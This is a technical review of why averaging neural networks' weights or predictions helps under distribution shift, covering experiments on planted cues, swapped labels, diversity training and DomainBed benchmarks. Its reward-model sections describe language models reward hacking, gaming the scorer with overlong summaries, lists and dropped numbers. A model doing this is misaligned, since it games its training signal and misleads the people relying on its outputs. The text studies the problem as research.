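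The results were less clear on three datasets with diversity shift, including PACS. On average, the game's calibration error varied less between domains than ordinary training's did, but it varied more on one of the three datasets. The game's mean accuracy on the unseen domains was 76.7%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training. This difference is weak evidence about which method is more accurate, because Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early to bring the methods to similar accuracy.

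## Controlled experiments with planted cues and corrupted labels

The competing explanations disagree about which features an averaged model uses, and nobody knows exactly which features a network relies on in ordinary photographs. Several groups have therefore built datasets in which they plant cues or corrupt labels, so they can check what each model learned and how much of it survives averaging.

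### Many unreliable cues or one

Lin and colleagues built a dataset called MultiColorMNIST to match their theory of spurious feature diversification. Each image shows a handwritten digit, whose shape is the only invariant feature, and 32 patches of colour. In the training data, the digit determines the colour of every patch, so every image of a 5, for example, has a white first patch and a yellow second patch. In the test data, each patch keeps its training colour with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes one of ten colours at random.

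They trained pairs of small two-layer networks from different initial weights and averaged each pair's predictions. At $p=0.70$, the two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% on average over twenty repetitions, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. At $p=0.90$, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%. The gain was largest, at about 7 percentage points, for $p$ between 0.70 and 0.75, and smaller under milder and more severe shifts.

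In a control dataset, SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches of an image have the same colour, which leaves only one spurious cue. Averaging gained nothing there. A separate set of runs with larger ensembles gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| $p$ | 32 cues, 1 network | 32 cues, 2 networks | 32 cues, 4 networks | 32 cues, 16 networks | One cue, 1 network | One cue, 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
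| 0.70 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.80 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 64.9 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
| 0.90 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 32.7 | 34.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

A classifier that used only the colour in SingleColorMNIST would be right with probability $1-0.9p$, because a randomly chosen colour is the correct one a tenth of the time. That gives 37%, 28% and 19% for the three rows, almost exactly what the networks scored. Evidently they had all learned to use the colour and ignore the digit, so they made the same mistakes and averaging could not cancel them.

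With 32 separate cues, the networks can differ in which patches they use. Lin and colleagues checked this by blacking out one patch at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed. Each network was sensitive to a different subset of patches, and the ensemble was sensitive to more patches than any single network.

Even the ensemble of sixteen networks relied on the patches very unevenly. A classifier that gave all 32 patches an equal vote would be right about 98% of the time at $p=0.70$, compared with 86.8% for the ensemble. A single network that weighted the patches equally would therefore do better than the ensemble, so averaging is apparently not a very efficient way to spread reliance over many cues.

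Spurious feature diversification predicted both the gain with many cues and the absence of a gain with a single cue. The variance explanation fits these results just as well, including the smaller gain from each additional network. The two datasets therefore cannot distinguish between the explanations.

The experiment counts against the idea that prediction ensembles help by concentrating on reliable features, because here the ensemble gained while using more spurious ones. Flat minima cannot explain the gain either, because it came from averaging predictions rather than weights. The experiment does not test the run-invariance explanation. Lin and colleagues did not average weights on this dataset because they had no suitable pre-trained network to start from.

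The result also complicates the rule that averaging helps under diversity shift and fails under correlation shift, because averaging helped here under what is a correlation shift at the level of individual patches. Every patch colour in the test data appeared in training, and only the colours' relation to the digit changed.

The formula for bias that Ramé and colleagues derived in 2022 can account for this. In training, all 32 patches always indicated the same digit, so an image whose patches indicate different digits could not have occurred, and any error on it counts as support mismatch. The same is true of a 5 in the colour used for 3s in SingleColorMNIST. Training does not constrain the prediction in either case, but the runs disagree on the patch images and all make the same choice on the coloured digits. The type of shift is therefore a poor guide to whether averaging will help, which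 depends more on whether the runs make different mistakes.

These spurious cues are also fairly benign. Even at $p=0.90$, a patch shows the right colour 19% of the time and each wrong colour only 9% of the time, so every additional patch adds some information about the digit. More cues would not help in this way if each pointed away from the right answer.

### A single cue that reverses

The version of Colored MNIST that Ramé and colleagues used for their 2022 test has three domains. The colour matches the label in 90% of the images in the first domain, 80% in the second and only 10% in the third, so colour is misleading in the third. A classifier that used only colour would score 10% there. One that used only the shape of the digit would score at most 75%, because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

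They trained on the first two domains and tested on the third. They chose each method's settings in two ways, first by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains and then by accuracy on the test domain. The second way uses labelled data from a domain that is supposed to be unseen. Fishr, in the last row, is another method that trains for invariance across domains.

| Method | Accuracy, settings chosen on training domains (%) | Accuracy, settings chosen on test domain (%) |
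|---|---|---|
| Single network (ERM) | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| Average of weights along one run | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 networks | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Weight average of 20 networks | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Weight average of 60 networks | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Weight average of selected networks | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 10.2 | 58.5 |
| Fishr | 10.1 | 58.9 |

With settings chosen on the training domains, every method scored about 10%, which is what a classifier that used only the colour would score. The weight average of 20 networks still worked on the other two domains, scoring 69.1% and 72.6% when each served as the test domain, compared with 71.5% and 73.3% for a single network.

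In the second column, a single network scored 21.5% and the average of 20 scored only 10.6%, but this gap doesn't show that averaging does harm, because the single network was chosen with access to the test domain. That access lets the experimenter pick an unusual run that relies a little less on colour, whereas the plain averages include every run. The invariance methods' whole advantage came from the same access. Without it, they relied on colour as much as ordinary training did.

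The variance explanation predicted that averaging would not help here, as do the other explanations. Colour is the only spurious cue and every run learns it, so the runs have no diversity to exploit and a weight average keeps the cue. The result is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that weight averaging by itself filters out features that are unreliable across domains. It is also a problem for the view that averaged weights generalise better to new domains because they lie in flatter regions, unless shifts of this kind are an exception.

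### Swapped preference labels

Neither experiment so far shows whether averaging weights does anything that averaging predictions does not. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues corrupted labels to test whether weight averages memorise wrong labels less than prediction ensembles do, as run-invariance predicts.

Their members were reward models, which are language models trained to score text as people would. Developers use these scores to train other language models. A reward model learns from pairs of texts, each labeled to show which text is better. Here the texts were summaries of Reddit posts, and the labels came from a large language model, PaLM-L, rather than from people.

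Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and fine-tuned several smaller models on the corrupted data. They combined the models in pairs, averaging either their weights or their scores, and compared the accuracy of the two combinations on four sets of data. The out-of-domain set contained 92,000 pairs of summaries written by language models other than those that wrote the training summaries. The table gives the approximate range of accuracies they plotted for one pair of models and its averages.

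| Data | Accuracy range (%) | Weight average compared with prediction ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49 | Lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89.4–90.2 | Slightly lower |
| New pairs from the training distribution | 76.6–77.8 | Similar or slightly higher |
| Pairs from the new distribution | 70.8–71.6 | Higher |

In the first row, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. As run-invariance predicts, the weight average memorised less, and it improved relative to the ensemble as the data moved further from the training set.

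The differences are small, however, and the paper's description of the weight average as "far better" on new distributions overstates them. Across all the pairs of models tested, the gap between the weight average and the ensemble ranged from about −6 to +2 percentage points, with the largest gaps on the swapped labels. Out of domain, the weight average's advantage was therefore at most about 2 points, and it was less than 1 point for the pair in the table. The test set is large enough to detect such differences, since the sampling error of an accuracy near 71% is only about 0.15 points with 92,000 comparisons.

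Weight averaging also left most of the memorisation in place. A model that had memorised none of the swapped labels would still match roughly 23% of them, because it would rank about 77% of the pairs correctly. The models in the table and their averages matched at least 45%.

This experiment separates some of the explanations. Variance reduction alone does not predict a consistent difference between weight averages and prediction ensembles, but run-invariance does, and the predicted direction matches the results on all four sets. The theory of Lin and colleagues also allows weight averages to do better out of domain, provided the runs share more invariant features than spurious ones. An explanation based on flat minima could also fit the results.

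The weight average was less accurate than the ensemble on the correctly labelled training pairs as well as on the swapped ones, so it fitted the training set less closely. This could also explain the results, and stronger regularisation or shorter training could have a similar effect on a single model. The four accuracies show that weight averaging reduces memorisation, but not that it does so by multiplying the rates at which runs learn each feature, as the theory in *WARM* proposes.

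Randomly swapped labels are also a favourable case for averaging. They follow no pattern, so a model can fit them only by memorising details of individual examples, and different runs may do this differently. Real annotators often make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relied mainly on length, the averaged model would probably do the same.

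### Training language models on averaged rewards

Ramé and colleagues developed the method to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a language model learns to get high scores from the reward model without producing better text. As training continues, the language model's summaries become less like those the reward model was trained on, so the distribution shift grows.

With correctly labelled training data, they trained one language model on the scores of a weight average of six reward models, and another on the scores of the best single reward model. PaLM-L rated the first model's summaries better in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten reward models delayed the decline in quality but did not raise the peak. They suggest the peak did not rise because the last four reward models were individually less accurate.

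These gains look much larger than the differences in reward-model accuracy. One possible reason is that training keeps pushing the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates, so a small improvement in the reward model can have a large effect on the final text. But these results are weak evidence about why weight averaging helps. The judge was the same model that had labelled the training data, and the experiments included prediction ensembles of only two reward models, to limit computing costs. In the fair comparison, between a weight average of two and an ensemble of two, the weight average also did better, according to a larger reward model used as an independent check.

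### Shared and unshared shortcuts

When label errors are random, nobody knows which features each run used to memorise them. Planting shortcuts in the data makes it easier to trace what each run learned. In BERT experiments by Zaman and colleagues, averaging fine-tuned copies removed the shortcut rules that only one copy had learned but kept a rule that two copies shared.

Zaman and colleagues applied each rule to only a small part of the film reviews. They also inserted the rule's special tokens at random into a quarter of the remaining reviews, which kept their ordinary labels. Each copy therefore had to learn both the rule and how to judge a review, and the researchers could measure the two skills separately.

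Conflict among the six rules cannot alone account for the forgetting. If it could, any model exposed to all six datasets would give the rules up, but a single model trained on the combined data lost only a few of the shortcuts. The weight average of the six separate copies lost almost all of them.

Another comparison used two overlapping rules. Under the first, either of two special tokens determines the label. Under the second, the same tokens determine it only when a third "context" token is present. The first rule also solves every example made for the second, so both copies answered those examples correctly. But when Zaman and colleagues moved from one copy's weights to the other's, accuracy on these shortcut examples dropped partway. They interpret this as one skill replacing the other, with almost no point at which both worked.

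A prediction ensemble could not fail in this way, because if two members both favour the correct one of two labels, so does their average. The drop therefore suggests that weight averaging preserves mechanisms the models share, and that agreeing on the answers is not enough. The evidence is limited because either rule is enough to label the second set of examples correctly, which made the loss there hard to see.

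Zaman and colleagues also estimated which weights mattered for each skill, using Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's output depends on each weight. Skills that two copies shared typically relied on similar weights, and unshared skills relied on different ones. This suggests a simple mechanism, in which averaging keeps a change both copies made to a weight and halves a change only one made.

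They ran a similar test with social biases in a tweet classifier. These biases rely on cues in how people write, which are closer to the spurious features of real data than the artificial planted tokens are. They trained one copy of the classifier on tweets selected so that men had written 80% of the positive ones and 20% of the negative ones. For the other copy, they used the same split with young authors in place of men. Averaging the two copies' weights reduced the measured biases by up to 68% without lowering accuracy.

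Run-invariance predicted all of these results. Spurious feature diversification predicts most of them too, because an average gives less weight to a cue that only one member uses. The shared shortcut survived, which rules out the idea that weight averaging selects features for their reliability. As with the film reviews, the two tweet classifiers differed by design, so the experiment does not show how often runs on the same data would learn different biases.

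Whether this forgetting is desirable depends on the purpose. In *On Defining Neural Averaging*, Lee and Ngo (2025) want an averaged network to retain what each member learned. By their criterion, it should perform better on each member's own training data than on new data, which in *WARM* would count as memorisation. They treat plain weight averaging as a single pass of gradient descent towards the members' weights, and propose using more passes or a different optimiser. On photographs of landmarks, more passes raised test accuracy. These tests had no planted cues, so the improvement does not show which features the averaged networks kept.

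### Averaging networks that use different cues

Weight averaging can dilute a spurious cue only if some of the averaged models do not use it and the resulting model still performs well. These two requirements may conflict. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied whether loss can stay low along a straight line between the weights of networks that rely on different cues.

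They define a network's mechanism by the properties it is invariant to. A network is invariant to a property if changing only that property of an image does not raise the network's loss. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same properties. This definition extends the oldest sense of invariance and does not involve domains.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 images with a 3 × 3 pixel box added at a position that depended on the class. Networks learn such a simple cue before they learn to recognise objects. One ResNet-18 was trained on images with the box and another on images without it. Moving the box to a random position greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but did not affect the second's, which confirmed that the two networks used different cues.

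Lubana and colleagues found no straight path of low loss between the two networks, even after re-ordering the units of one to match the other. They easily found a curved path, however, by training an intermediate set of weights for a quadratic curve to pass through. The two solutions therefore belong to one connected region of low loss, but their weight average, the midpoint of the straight line between them, lies outside it.

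They conclude that two networks must rely on different mechanisms if a loss barrier remains between them after allowing for such re-ordering, but the matching procedure might miss a re-ordering that would remove the barrier. Networks without a barrier may also use different cues. For example, the BERT copies of Zaman and colleagues relied on different shortcuts, yet their weight average still classified ordinary reviews well.

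The two cases probably differ because of what the networks had in common. The BERT copies started from the same pre-trained weights, and each had also learned to judge reviews, so the average kept that skill. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, one network had learned little except the position of the box, which was of no use to the other.

This result limits how far spurious feature diversification can explain weight averaging. A prediction ensemble can combine networks however different their cues are, but weight averaging requires networks similar enough that loss stays low along the path between their weights. The result does not contradict the variance explanation or test the claim that weight averages favour run-invariant features.

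The shared start that makes fine-tuned networks easy to average can also preserve a spurious cue. A fine-tuned network is often linearly connected to the pre-trained network it came from. Lubana and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on clean data may therefore fail to remove a spurious cue the pre-trained network relied on. They propose a fine-tuning method designed to find weights separated from the pre-trained ones by a loss barrier. On their synthetic datasets, it reduced reliance on the planted cues more than several earlier methods did.

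## Experiments that make the averaged models more or less alike

If averaging works by cancelling differences between the models, the gain should grow when the models are less alike and disappear when they are nearly identical. Several groups have tested this by changing the models' training runs, data, loss functions or pre-training.

### Members from one run or several

Ramé and colleagues (2022) used OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four domains. They trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs, and tested on artworks. They averaged the weights of two to nine networks, taken either from a single run at intervals of 50 batches or from separate runs with different settings.

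Their main measure of diversity is the *ratio-error*. For a pair of members, it divides the number of test images that only one member gets wrong by the number that both get wrong. Suppose two members each misclassify 40 of 100 images. If they share 30 errors, the ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. If they share 20, it is 40/20, or 2.

The weight average gained more over its members' mean accuracy when this ratio was higher. The gain also rose more steeply with diversity when the average included more networks, as the factor $(M-1)/M$ on the covariance term implies. Networks from separate runs had higher ratios than snapshots of one run. Ramé and colleagues then ranked 60 networks of each kind by validation accuracy and added them one at a time to a separate average for each kind. The two averages started with the same accuracy, but the one built from separate runs gradually became more accurate than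 the other.

Mixing training methods raised accuracy a little more. With 60 networks, the weight average classified 67.7% of the artworks correctly when all its members were trained ordinarily, and 68.4% when all were trained with Mixup, which blends training images. Averaging networks trained with either of these methods or with CORAL, an alignment method, reached 69.1%. These figures have no error estimates, and with 20 networks the corresponding differences were about as large as the variation between repetitions.

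The ratio-error is an imperfect measure of diversity because it also depends on accuracy. If two models err independently, the ratio is 3 when each has an error rate of 40%, and 8 when each has an error rate of 20%. Ramé and colleagues found the same trend with a second diversity measure, so accuracy probably doesn't fully explain it.

### Why a gain from diversity does not identify the mechanism

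These results show that differences between members matter, but not which kinds of difference. For example, two networks might both rely on an animal's shape but err on different images because each has learned it imperfectly. In a second pair, one network might rely partly on the background and the other partly on fur. The second pair could make the same predictions as the first on every test image. The pairs would then have the same ratio-error and gain equally from a prediction ensemble, although only the networks in the second pair rely on different spurious features.

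For squared error, the gain from averaging equals the variance of the members' predictions, whatever causes that variance. A new seed, data order or learning rate can change both the random errors a network makes and the features it learns, so changing any of these cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by holding the amount of disagreement fixed and varying its source, or by removing individual cues from the images, as Lin and colleagues did with their coloured patches.

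More disagreement does not guarantee a gain in accuracy either. For a majority vote between two classes, *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) gives the identity

$$E_{\mathrm{vote}}=\bar E-D_{\mathrm{good}}+D_{\mathrm{bad}}.$$

Here $\bar E$ is the members' mean error. $D_{\mathrm{good}}$ measures how often members disagree with the majority when the majority is right, and $D_{\mathrm{bad}}$ how often they disagree when it is wrong. If two of three members are right about an image, the vote lowers the error from one third to zero. If only one is right, the same amount of disagreement comes with a rise in error from two thirds to one.

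### Members too far apart or too close together

Like extreme training settings, starting runs with different random weights in the final classification layer can push members too far apart for weight averaging. In the OfficeHome experiments, weight averages of such runs could do worse than their members.

Different training data can have the same effect. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of a network on separate halves of a dataset, with the same initial weights and the same random choices during training. With batches of 32 images, all but the shallowest networks developed loss barriers, even when both halves contained the same mix of classes. Larger batches or lower learning rates partly removed the barriers. In some cases where the barrier was small, models between the two sets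 of weights still lost up to 15% in accuracy.

Hepburn and colleagues also found that networks without a barrier between them gave the same wrong answer more often than networks in separate low-loss regions, so the conditions that make weights easy to average also leave fewer errors for averaging to cancel. These networks did not start from a pre-trained model. Fine-tuned networks, such as the BERT copies of Zaman and colleagues, may still be easy to average when their training data differ more.

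At the other extreme are ensembles designed to save computation. BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix per layer, and each member multiplies its rows and columns by a few learned factors of its own. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and four members, that takes 1,008,000 numbers instead of four million. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared it with an ensemble of independently trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on heavily corrupted versions of the same images:

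| Method | Accuracy, original images (%) | Accuracy, corrupted images (%) | Disagreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 | 55.8 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 54.7 | 0.008 |
| Dropout at test time | 93.6 | 57.8 | 0.088 |
| Independent networks | 95.2 | 57.5 | 0.176 |

The last column measures disagreement between members by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if they all predict the same probabilities. BatchEnsemble's members barely differed and their average gained no accuracy, which is expected if averaging works by cancelling differences. But the gain is not proportional to disagreement. Dropout, which averages predictions from one network with random units switched off, gained as much accuracy on the corrupted images as the independent networks did, with half the disagreement. Zamyatin and colleagues note that BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better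 results with larger networks and longer training.

Fine-tuned networks have a milder version of the same problem. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) notes that ensembles of networks fine-tuned from one pre-trained model gain much less than ensembles of networks trained from scratch. The paper combines a large network with a much smaller one that has its own pre-training, and uses validation data to decide how much weight to give each network's predictions. Once the small network was big enough to add about 10% to the computation, the pair was consistently more accurate than the large network alone, including on ImageNet-V2. But when the two networks' predictions were weighted equally, adding a very small network made the results significantly worse. A second network therefore helps only if the benefit of its different errors outweighs the harm from its lower accuracy.

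### Training members to disagree

None of these interventions controls what the members disagree about. If every run relies on the same easy spurious cue, as on Colored MNIST, more runs will not produce a member that uses the invariant feature. Two methods from 2022 are designed to produce one by using unlabelled data in which the spurious and invariant features predict different classes.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. It trains a first model $h_1$ in the ordinary way. A second model $h_2$ then learns the same labelled data, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. With two classes, the penalty for an unlabelled input is

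$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' predicted probabilities. The expression in brackets is the probability that two labels drawn from these predictions differ. If both models give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

Suppose colour and shape both determine the label in training, and the first model uses only colour. Pagliardini and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that the second model will then use only shape, provided the unlabelled data contain colours and shapes in new combinations. In an experiment with digits whose colour matched their class in every training image, an ordinary network scored 12.3% on randomly coloured digits, and the better D-BAT model scored 90.2%. The unlabelled images came from the test distribution. In a second version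 of the experiment, the unlabelled images showed digits from classes absent from both training and testing. The ordinary network then scored 27.1%, and the better D-BAT model scored 90.1%.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which uses one network with several output layers, or *heads*. Each head learns to fit the labelled data, and a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled data towards statistical independence. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another may be using the same feature in reverse. A second stage obtains labels for the images on which the heads disagree most, usually 16 of them, and keeps the head that classifies those images best.

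In a test of DivDis on bird pictures, every waterbird in training appeared over water and every landbird over land. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using extra labels to choose the better of the two networks gave 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. Extra labels helped little unless training had produced a head that did not rely on the background.

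These methods have an advantage over ordinary averaging when they use unlabelled images from the test domain, which is then not strictly unseen. The D-BAT tests that use unlabelled data from a different distribution are therefore more relevant to domain generalisation. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a later method that does not need a separate unlabelled set.

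### Choosing one member or averaging them

Both methods can produce a good member without producing a good average. Suppose the colour-based model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9 and the shape-based model gives the right class 0.8. The average gives the right class only 0.45, so it picks the wrong one. Pagliardini and colleagues instead use such averages as a sign that the answer is uncertain.

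The table compares the two options for pairs of models. The Camelyon17 task is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Waterbirds is a version of the bird task with a weaker link between bird and background.

| Test data | Source of unlabelled data | Ordinary single model (%) | Ordinary ensemble (%) | Chosen D-BAT member (%) | D-BAT ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Test distribution | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
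| Camelyon17 | Test hospital | 80.3 | 80.9 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Another hospital | 80.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| OfficeHome | Test domain | 50.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| OfficeHome | Another domain | 51.7 | 53.9 | 51.7 | 54.5 |

Choosing one member worked better than averaging on Waterbirds and Camelyon17. Averaging worked better on OfficeHome, where disagreement training improved on the ordinary ensemble by less than a percentage point. Averaging seems to work better when both members are about equally good and make different mistakes, and selection when one has learned a much better feature.

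Selecting a model also requires information that averaging does not. If two models are both perfect on the training domains, more labelled data from those domains cannot show which will work elsewhere. Someone has to label images from a new domain or inspect which features each model uses. The success of D-BAT and DivDis is therefore evidence that a network can learn the invariant feature when training encourages diverse predictions, but not that averaging preserves it.

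### How much depends on the unlabelled data

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT and DivDis each work best under narrow conditions. They varied the share of unlabelled images on which the spurious cue gives the right answer. D-BAT did best when this share was zero, and DivDis did best when it was one half. At other shares, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, even though an oracle always chose the better model.

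With two classes, if the first model is wrong about every unlabelled image, a second model that always disagrees with it must be right every time. If the first model is right half the time, a model that always disagrees with it does no better than guessing. In that case, the predictions of a model that is always right are independent of the first model's. Each penalty therefore depends on an assumption about how often the spurious cue fails.

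Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone does not guarantee accuracy. For example, if two test images both show cows, three models could label them cow–camel, camel–cow and camel–camel. Any two of these models agree on at most one image, so they are diverse by the paper's definition, but none labels more than half of the images correctly. In general, for $n$ test images in two classes, there are always $2n-1$ diverse models that do no better than guessing.

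In practice, the second model learns a useful feature only if its architecture and pre-training favour one. On two standard datasets, replacing the best combination of architecture and pre-training with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and adding further diverse models did not make up the loss. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. With another, it reached 55.4% and 77.0%, respectively.

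Two further papers give reasons for caution. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that common loss functions for maximising disagreement can reach their minimum without maximising it, and places D-BAT in the same family of methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) finds that the methods that work best differ across benchmarks of this kind, which include Waterbirds.

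### When forced diversity does harm

D-BAT and DivDis encourage disagreement only on separate, unlabelled data. Other methods reward it on the labelled training data. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with four such rewards, which they could also reverse to discourage diversity.

Abe and colleagues found that rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it harmed 61% and made no significant difference to 29%. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy, while moderate and strong rewards for diversity lowered this to 71.1% and 70.2%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of test images for CIFAR-10. That is a mild shift, so the results may not carry over to a change from photographs to sketches.

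They attribute the harm to the large networks' many confident, correct predictions. Suppose two members each give the right class a probability of 0.95, so the ensemble's cross-entropy is 0.051. Rewarding diversity might move these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.50, which raises the members' mean loss to 0.352. Averaging now lowers the loss by 0.057 relative to that mean, whereas before it made no difference, but the ensemble's loss is still 0.294, nearly six times what it was. Small networks make more unconfident or wrong predictions, on which disagreement can help.

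Two checks support this explanation. Large networks that predict unbounded numbers instead of classes could benefit from the reward, and the reward did less harm to classifiers trained to be less confident.

Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 ensembles from existing networks. At the same average member performance, ensembles with mixed architectures did slightly better than ensembles with one architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. Diversity therefore increases the gain from averaging when it barely lowers the members' performance, but if the members are much weaker, the ensemble can still be worse despite a larger gain.

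### Changing only the pre-training seed

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the ensemble members' starting point but kept their size, architecture and fine-tuning data the same. They pre-trained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles of five reward models from the same pre-training seed with ensembles of five from different ones.

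All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on new data from the training distribution. Their scores diverged on text that was selected to score highly or written by a model trained to score highly, especially if the reward models had different pre-training seeds. When two reward models with different pre-training seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate texts, they chose different texts more than half the time.

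The ensembles' results followed the same order. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among candidate summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one. The rate was 85.3% for the average single reward model, 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% for ensembles whose members differed in pre-training seed. When a separate language model was the judge, ensembles with different pre-training seeds again did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly in choosing among chatbot answers.

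This is stronger causal evidence than the correlation between diversity and gain on OfficeHome, because members of both kinds of ensemble come from the same pool and are equally good on average. It suggests that the shared starting point of fine-tuned models limits what averaging can achieve. The seed determined both the initial weights and the sample of pre-training text, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether the extra disagreement came from different features or from random errors in using the same ones.

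### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles whose members were pre-trained with different seeds allowed reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot on an ensemble's scores, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training on the individual reward models produced similar changes, so the ensemble had no member whose scores would offset them.

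Adding more members would not have helped, because averaging does not remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for training. When the members share a bias, training with a growing ensemble leads to the language model that is best for the biased mean reward.

Such errors persist because changing the seed leaves the preference data, and the shortcuts they support, unchanged. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so every reward model could learn that longer is better. The data contained no summaries as long as those that later training produced, so the models could not learn from them where this rule stops working. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the generated text away from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The scores there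 may be unreliable even when the models disagree little.

More comparisons of the same kind may not help. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe reliance on length, flattery and style as common in reward models, and note that preference data fit many different reward functions, however large the sample. Correcting one shortcut directly can also strengthen another. When they added a length penalty to a single reward model's scores, the language model trained on those scores gave shorter answers but became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. When trained without the penalty, the language model kept its original levels of confidence and accuracy.

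## Benchmark comparisons on held-out domains

Averaging models consistently gives higher accuracy than ordinary training on benchmarks of real images, where the cues were not added deliberately. These benchmarks provide much less evidence about why accuracy improves.

### The DomainBed protocol

Most papers on averaging report scores on DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built to compare methods under equal conditions. It began with seven datasets. Later comparisons usually leave out the two made from handwritten digits and use the other five:

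| Dataset | Content of the domains | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 4 | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 4 | 5 | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | Everyday objects in four styles | 4 | 65 | 15,588 |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals at four camera sites | 4 | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 6 | 345 | 586,575 |

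Researchers hold out each domain in turn and usually fine-tune a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The main score is the mean over domains within each dataset and then over datasets, so PACS counts as much as DomainNet, which has almost 60 times as many images.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the learning rate, the other settings and when to stop training. They compared three rules. The first sets aside 20% of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on that data. The second holds out each training domain in turn. The third uses labelled data from the test domain. They include this rule for reference but do not consider it valid for benchmarking. Most of the averaging papers use the first rule.

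They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. With the first selection rule, ordinary training (ERM) averaged 67.0% on the seven datasets. The eight other methods, most of them designed to exploit differences between domains, scored between 65.5% and 67.2%, and invariant risk minimisation scored 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three rules.

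This finding changed the field's baseline in 2020, but it did not show that invariance is useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the strong baseline partly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. For example, the random colour changes in their training images discourage a network from relying on colour, even without an invariance penalty.

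### Averaging along one run

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) reports a clear gain on this benchmark from averaging the weights of a single run. The method averages the weights after every training step within a window. The window opens when validation loss first stops falling and closes once that loss has stayed 20% to 30% above its level at the start of the window. The averaged network scored 66.9% on the five datasets.

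Cha and colleagues report that SWAD scored 3.6 points higher than the published overall score for ordinary training, 63.3%. Part of that gain came from training three times as long on DomainNet. When they gave ordinary training the same extra steps, its DomainNet accuracy rose from 40.9% to 44.0% and its overall score to 64.2%. SWAD's gain over this fairer baseline was 2.7 points.

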